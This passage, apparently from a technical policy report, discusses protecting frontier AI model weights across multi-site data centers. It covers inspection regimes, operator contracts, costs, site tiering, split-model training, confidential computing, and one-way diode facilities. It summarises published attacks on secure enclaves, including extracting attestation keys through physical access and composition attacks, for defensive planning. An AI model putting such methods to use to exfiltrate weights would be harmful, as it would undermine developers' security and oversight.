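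Certification also becomes outdated. Guo and Tomlinson point out that traditional audits check a site at one moment, while AI data centers change constantly. Suppose each site develops two mistakes a year that could let the weights out, and each mistake lasts until the next inspection. With annual inspections, a mistake lasts six months on average, so five sites have an average of five such mistakes at any moment. With daily automatic tests, a mistake lasts half a day on average, so the ten mistakes add up to about five days of exposure a year.

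OpenAI described a network misconfiguration in its training environment in September 2026, which shows why boundaries need continual testing. The table lists some tests that a developer could repeat at every site.

| Control | Possible test | How it might weaken |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | Have a stranger try to follow an employee inside | Staff hold doors for people they recognize |
| Vetting | Compare the entry log with the list of approved people | A supplier sends a substitute |
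| Outgoing connection | Try to send out a large file of random numbers | A temporary exception becomes permanent |
| Encrypted links | Switch off one device and see whether traffic stops | Technicians leave a bypass in place after a repair |
| Record of copies | Search for weights that aren't on the list | A researcher makes a working copy |
| Software | Try to run an unsigned program | One site postpones an update |
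| Disconnection | Cut the site off during a training run | The person with the authority changes jobs |

Some of these tests, such as trying to run an unsigned program, are easy to automate. Others need people to carry them out and could be done at random a few times a year. Chips can also provide attestation, a signed statement of what software they run, but this can't be used to tell who is physically near them.

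The hardware also needs checks before it arrives. The SL5 draft requires the developer to test a sample of AI chips, for example to confirm that they reject unsigned software. This should reveal a general design fault, but it is much less likely to catch a few altered chips. If someone tampered with 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 10 percent chance of including any of them.

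### Contracts with landlords and operators

A developer that rents its sites has to enforce the baseline through contracts. NIST says agreements with alternate sites should cover access rules and physical protection, among other things. Thiergart and colleagues want main contractors to pass security requirements on to their subcontractors. They also want the developer to look into the two tiers of suppliers behind its direct suppliers. At Abilene, the chain of contracts would probably run from OpenAI through Oracle and the landlord to the company that supplies the guards.

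A useful contract would give the developer the right to test a site without warning, refuse entry to particular people, and disconnect the site without asking permission. It would also require the operator to announce supplier changes in advance and require that drives be destroyed when the lease ends. The developer has the most bargaining power before it signs, because moving out is expensive once it has installed tens of thousands of chips.

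The developer may also have to pay for the improvements, because an operator has much less to lose from a theft. Wiley Rein's lawyers note that Guo and Tomlinson describe security as a responsibility shared by operators, tenants and model owners, but emphasize operators' duties more. If operators have to pay for protections that mainly benefit their tenants, they will probably try to do as little as possible.

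A public standard could make these negotiations easier. An operator that serves several developers would rather meet one set of requirements than a different set for each, and it could spread the cost across those developers. The Foundation for American Innovation recommends writing new AI requirements as overlays on existing standards, which would let operators build on work they have already done.

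### Cost and time

Thiergart and colleagues don't estimate what SL5 would cost. Delay might well be the largest expense. Chips worth $10 billion that last five years lose about $167 million in value each month, so waiting three months for a secure building would cost $500 million. Employing 50 guards for a year at $100,000 each would cost $5 million, or 1% as much.

The delay could still be worthwhile. If it let the developer cut a weak site's risk from 10 percent to 1 percent, the $860 million annual benefit in the earlier example would cover the cost of the delay in about seven months. This holds only if a theft would cost the developer $10 billion and the developer does not lose even more by falling behind its rivals.

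Guo and Tomlinson recommend building protections in from the start, which is much cheaper than adding them later. A continuous shielded shell is difficult to add to a hall full of running machines. If the developer had to close five sites one after another, for three months each, the idle chips would cost about $2.5 billion, before construction costs. A new site could be built with the same shell without interrupting any training.

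But a new data center takes about 33 months to build at Microsoft's pace in Wisconsin, so one meant to open at the end of 2028 would have had to start around March 2026, the month the SL5 draft appeared. The first Fairwater buildings in Wisconsin and Atlanta predate the draft, so bringing the whole network up to the standard would mean rebuilding parts of them or leaving them out.

Chips also have a long lead time, because a manufacturer has to include features such as protected memory before it finalizes a chip's design. Thiergart and colleagues warn that these features can take years to develop. A developer that buys whatever is available will have different generations of chips at different sites, with different protections. It could keep its most valuable weights on the newest chips and use the older ones for less sensitive models.

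Government support could reduce the cost for individual companies. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo proposes a US national program to develop the necessary hardware, software, facilities and personnel security. Some of this work, such as designing a secure building, needs to be done only once, so it would be wasteful for every developer to do it separately.

### When uniformity backfires

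A common baseline can increase the risk of theft if it is set too low. Suppose four sites each have a 1 percent annual risk and a fifth has 10 percent. The developer and its landlords agree on a standard that leaves every site with a 3 percent risk. The fifth site is now much safer, but the other four now have weaker security. If thieves try every site, the total risk rises slightly, from 13.5 to 14.1 percent. If a single thief always attacks the weakest site, the risk falls from 10 to 3 percent.

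Negotiations could easily produce a weak standard. If every operator has to agree to it, the one with the oldest buildings or the smallest budget can hold out for requirements it can already meet. The others could then cite the standard as an excuse to do no more. A company that chooses an easy Security Goal under the EU's code could get the same result without negotiating.

To avoid this, the developer can set the baseline itself and treat it as a minimum, so that sites with stronger protections have to keep them. Operators can negotiate how to meet a requirement, but not which attackers their site has to withstand. The developer also has to be willing to leave a site out. In the example above, training at only the four strong sites would reduce the total risk to 3.9 percent, compared with 4.9 percent if the fifth site were brought up to their level.

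Leaving out one of five equal-sized sites would reduce the developer's computing power for that training run by a fifth, so there will be strong pressure to make an exception. A temporary exception is especially dangerous during training, because thieves need to copy the weights only once and will still have them after the site improves its security. The excluded site can still do other work, such as running older models or experiments that don't need the protected weights.

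## Designs in which some sites never hold readable weights

A developer that can't bring every site up to the same security standard can leave less to steal at the weaker ones. It could give those sites work that doesn't need the weights, give each site only part of the model, or send them weights that only the chips can read. It could also keep the weights inside a few extremely restricted buildings.

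### Other work for the weaker sites

Tiering restricts the final training of the best model to the most secure sites, while the others run experiments, train smaller models or prepare data. A thief who breaks into a less secure site might get a small model or some test results, but not the best model's weights.

Sites that never hold the protected weights in readable form would have plenty of other work to do. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* notes that training used to dominate spending on computing, but that running models and ongoing research appear to take a growing share. In the SL5 draft, Thiergart and colleagues include a form of tiering by letting lower-risk models run outside the Weight Enclaves. They also suggest that a protected model could write a high-level plan for an experiment and send it to less capable models to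 carry out. A plan is only a few pages of text, so it could be sent even under a very tight bandwidth cap.

The main drawback of tiering is delay. Suppose a final training run would take 40 days on five sites with equal computing power. On only the two most secure sites, it would take 100 days. The other three could meanwhile run experiments that would otherwise have waited, so the developer would get about as much done over the year, but its new model would arrive two months later. Tiering needs no new technology. Microsoft, which has data centers around the world, trained its MAI-Base-1 model at a single site.

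The hard part is deciding which work is safe to send to a less secure site. Generating training data with the best model requires its weights, so a less secure site can do this job only with an older or smaller model. The generated text is also valuable, because a rival could use it for distillation. Thiergart and colleagues therefore count a protected model's outputs among the things to protect.

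Experiments can also reveal how to build the next model. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues warn that protecting this knowledge from the most capable states could require isolated facilities and intensive vetting, much like protecting weights. They leave each organization to decide which insights justify the cost. Tiering therefore reduces the number of sites where the weights can be stolen, but a breach at the other sites can still do harm, especially if they share passwords with the better-protected ones.

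### A part of the model at each site

In pipeline parallelism, each site holds only some of the model's layers. No site can compute a prediction or its error alone, so the sites can't work independently for many steps as they do in low-communication training. They have to send activations, the intermediate results, over the link between them at every step.

Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, describes how the company Pluralis did this over the internet, with some connections as slow as 80 megabits per second. For a model with 7.5 billion weights, a passage of about 4,000 tokens produces 67 megabytes of activations at each boundary between parts, which take about five seconds to send at 100 megabits per second. If each of the model's 32 layers were on a separate machine, one pass through the model would take about three minutes.

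Pluralis changed the model's design so that the activations contain much less independent information. A machine can then send about a hundredth as much data, and the next machine can reconstruct the rest exactly. The company used this method to train the model on more than 1,700 consumer graphics chips around the world.

If the same compression worked for a model with two trillion weights, it would cut the traffic in each direction from the 2 terabytes per step estimated earlier to 20 gigabytes. With five-second steps, the link would need to carry 32 gigabits per second. At that speed, half of the model could cross in about eight minutes, so the link would hardly slow down a thief who controls both sites.

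Half of a model is useless on its own, though a thief could try to train replacements for the missing layers or steal the rest later. Because training changes weights gradually, halves copied a few days apart would probably work together fairly well. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026) presents a way to stop halves copied at different times from working together.

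The method regularly changes both sides of each boundary in ways that cancel out. As a simplified example, suppose that on Monday the first site doubles all its outputs and the second halves all its inputs. The model as a whole works as before. On Tuesday, the first site triples its outputs, making them six times the original, and the second divides its inputs by a further three. A thief who combines the first site's weights from Monday with the second's from Tuesday gets numbers that are a third of what they should be. The real method multiplies the weights by large random matrices, which the machines then discard, so the thief can't easily work out the correction.

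Long and colleagues tested this on a model with about a billion weights, giving the thief every layer, but copied at different times during training. The reassembled model at first predicted text about as badly as an untrained one. Repairing it took at least 60 percent of the computation needed to train it from scratch.

With only two sites, repair might be much easier. In the experiment, every layer was a separate part, so the thief had a mismatch at every boundary, whereas a model split into two halves would have only one. The defense also assumes that an attacker controls a small share of the machines. It wouldn't help if someone used an administrator's password to copy both halves at the same moment, or if the developer stored complete checkpoints in one place.

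When Long and colleagues made the random changes every 100 steps, training took only 1.6 percent longer. They simulated everything on single machines with small models. The pipeline itself may add more training time than the random changes, depending on the network link and the kind of model. Researchers have trained a split model with 7.5 billion weights over the internet, but there is little evidence about using this approach to protect a model hundreds of times larger.

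### Weights that only the chips can read

With confidential computing, a site can store the whole model in encrypted form without its staff being able to read it. The weights become readable only inside a protected environment, which the hardware closes off even from the server's operating system. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how this could work for running a finished model:

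1. The developer writes a program that loads the weights and runs the model. Others inspect it, and the developer records its fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the program.
2. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the site. People there can copy the files but can't read them.
3. When a server starts, its hardware takes the fingerprints of the startup software, the operating system and the program.
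4. The program creates a temporary pair of keys, one private and one public. The hardware signs a document that contains the fingerprints and the public key. This is the attestation.
5. A key service checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the fingerprints match the approved software.
6. The service encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it to the program.
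7. The program, which alone has the private key, unlocks the key to the weights and decrypts them inside the protected environment.

A thief who takes over the operating system or steals a drive gets only encrypted files. But the protection depends on every step working, including the inspection of the program, since an approved program with a hidden flaw could still leak the weights.

A server's main processor and its AI chips have to be verified separately. Intel offers a service that checks the processor's evidence and forwards the chips' evidence to NVIDIA, which checks it. NVIDIA also provides the expected fingerprints and reports whether a certificate is still valid. The site's operator doesn't control either company's service.

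The developer still has to decide where to put the key service. Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places:

| Place | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cloud company's own key service | It may already support attestation | Someone who takes over an administrator's account could change the rules and get the key |
| A machine the developer owns elsewhere | A hijacked cloud account can't change its rules | The developer has to build it securely and connect to it over an outside network |
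| Inside the protected environment | The key never leaves it | It is difficult to build, and may lose the key if it shuts down |

The cloud company's own key service is the weakest choice for a site whose operator the developer doesn't trust. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's two highest security levels as effectively requiring the key service to be inside the protected environment. RAND also calls for that environment to resist physical attacks.

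*A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a September 2026 open standard for releasing keys, which the company OPAQUE designed for developers whose customers want to run a model on their own machines. The key service sends each server a single-use challenge, so nobody can reuse an old attestation, and the developer can later withdraw access. OPAQUE tried the exchange on an NVIDIA chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration uses made-up evidence and a placeholder key, so it tests the logic but not the hardware.

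Training would be harder to protect this way, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave it out of their design. Engineers change training software often, and each new version needs a new inspection and fingerprint. The protected environment also has to encrypt every checkpoint and update before it leaves. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips to verify one another before exchanging data, without relying on the servers around them.

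### Speed and scale

NVIDIA reports that its protected chips run models at up to 98 percent of normal speed. *CloakLM* cites a much larger slowdown, with answers taking 10 to 20 percent longer. NVIDIA's figure is a best case from the company that sells the chips, and both figures come from running models rather than training them. If training slowed by similar amounts, a 100-day run would take 2 to 20 days longer.

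Scale is a bigger problem than speed. In August 2025, NVIDIA (2025) listed protected configurations of either one AI chip or eight chips from its older Hopper generation. In the multi-chip mode, it had removed the encryption between chips to improve performance. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the newer Vera Rubin NVL72 system extends protection to a whole rack of 72 chips. A run on 100,000 chips would fill about 1,400 such racks, and *CloakLM* warns that a single unprotected machine is enough to break the protection. There seems to be no public example of a leading model trained this way.

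### Gaps in current chips

Thiergart and colleagues list three ways in which current AI chips fall short of SL5.

The first concerns the main processor. NVIDIA's Blackwell chips rely on the processor's protected environment to keep other programs out of their memory and to check the code they run, so a flaw in the processor could expose the weights on the AI chip. Thiergart and colleagues want the AI chip to control these protections itself, and they point to Ascend-CC, a research design from 2024 that doesn't require trusting the processor.

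Current chips also can't prevent what the draft calls composition attacks. Each operation may be harmless and properly signed, but someone who controls the server could run approved operations in an unapproved order that leaks the weights. A chip could guard against this by accepting only approved sequences. Or the developer could combine many small operations into a few large ones and check that these can't leak anything, which wouldn't require new chips but would complicate the software.

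Chip vendors exclude physical attacks from their threat models, the lists of attacks their products should resist. The SL5 draft requires tamper protection wherever a chip holds readable data, possibly including a mechanism that erases the data. Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether chips that meet all their requirements will be available in time.

NVIDIA's protections are also difficult for outsiders to evaluate. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 security study, calls the system proprietary, highly complex and hard to inspect. The researchers had to reconstruct how it works before they could test it, and they reported the problems they found to NVIDIA.

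### Physical attacks

In 2025, several groups of researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can defeat some of these protections. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account of the most recent attack, TEE.fail, which was cheap and worked against the latest protections from all three chipmakers. The attacker also needs control of the server's operating system, which is a serious obstacle for a cleaner but not for a company that runs the data center.

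Researchers extracted the secret keys that processors use to sign attestations. The keys let them run work on an unprotected NVIDIA chip and still pass the checks for a protected one.

The vendors did not accept this as a failure of their products. AMD wrote in an October 2025 security bulletin that it planned no fix, because physical attacks were out of scope. Intel took the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025). In a notice about the earlier attacks, Intel (2025) said that a setting on newer processors gives additional protection against one of those attacks, and advised customers to understand how well the machines they rely on are physically protected.

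In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD announced fixes for a different flaw that also required physical access, even though it considered the flaw out of scope. AMD is also fixing a flaw that someone with administrator privileges could exploit through software, according to *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration*. A developer can therefore expect more help from vendors against hackers than against people who can handle the machines.

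Schneier objected that physical access is exactly what confidential computing is supposed to guard against. The objection is strong when a developer rents a site, because the operator's staff are among the people the developer most wants to keep out. Confidential computing is still useful against remote hackers, who may well account for most of the risk.

### Why a weak site matters again

Someone who extracts an attestation key from one server can make another machine look genuine because, as Pogorelec notes, a valid signature doesn't show whether the key was authorized or stolen. The key service would then send the decryption key for the weights to a machine the thief controls. Every copy encrypted under that key would become readable, including any that the developer had stored less carefully because they were encrypted.

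The developer should at least keep a list of its own servers and make its key service reject any other machine. Otherwise, a thief might be able to use a key from a server bought on the open market. Intel says owners can show during attestation which machines they control. With such a list, the thief needs a key from one of the developer's servers, and would look for the site where it is easiest to spend time alone with one.

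Confidential computing could still reduce the total risk a great deal. In the earlier example of four strong sites and one weak one, the total annual risk was 13.5 percent. Suppose remote hacking accounted for 8 of the weak site's 10 percentage points and physical access for the other 2, while physical access accounted for 0.1 points at each strong site. If confidential computing stopped all remote theft, the total would fall to about 2.4 percent. The weak site would account for 2 of those points, a larger share of the total than before.

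A key service could limit the damage by giving each server only the key to its own small slice of the model. But in fully sharded training, an impostor machine that joined the run could still collect all the layers as they passed through it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic also suggest keeping the key service offline except when someone needs to decrypt the weights. That could work for a model that starts once and runs for weeks. It would be much less practical for a training run like Meta's, which had a failure every 18 minutes, if machines needed new keys to rejoin.

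### Facilities with one-way links

A developer could confine weights to buildings designed to resist the most capable governments, instead of trying to protect them at ordinary sites. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes such facilities for running finished models at SL5. The design divides the system into strictly separated parts connected by one-way links called data diodes. A typical diode has a light source at one end of a fiber, a detector at the other, and no equipment for sending data back.

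The facility that holds the weights has as few features as possible, and engineers use mathematical proofs to check its most important components. Other sites can send questions and receive answers without holding the weights, so a thief who breaks into one of them gets no copy of the model. Someone who defeated the facility's defenses could still steal the whole model.

RAND believes developers could build these facilities today with proven technology. But it recommends starting with detailed designs and prototypes, and nobody has yet shown that the facilities work at scale. Their main drawback is inflexibility, because they have limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access. RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use.

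Running a finished model suits these restrictions fairly well. The weights enter once and stay the same, the software rarely has to change, and only short answers need to leave. In training, the weights change at every step, and engineers may have to change the software when something goes wrong. At the failure rate Meta estimated for 100,000 chips, a 100-day run would have about 8,000 failures. Software could handle many of these, but technicians would still need to enter the building often to replace broken parts.

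One-way links are a particularly bad fit for training across sites because each site has to both send and receive updates. Two diodes pointing in opposite directions would allow this, but an outgoing diode fast enough to send the updates could also be used to send out the weights.

Generating attempts for reinforcement learning is a better match, since the weights only have to enter the facility, not leave it. The facility would need to accept frequent updates to them, and its fixed software would limit the kinds of tasks the model could practice. The site that does the training would still hold readable weights, so a thief could steal them there instead.
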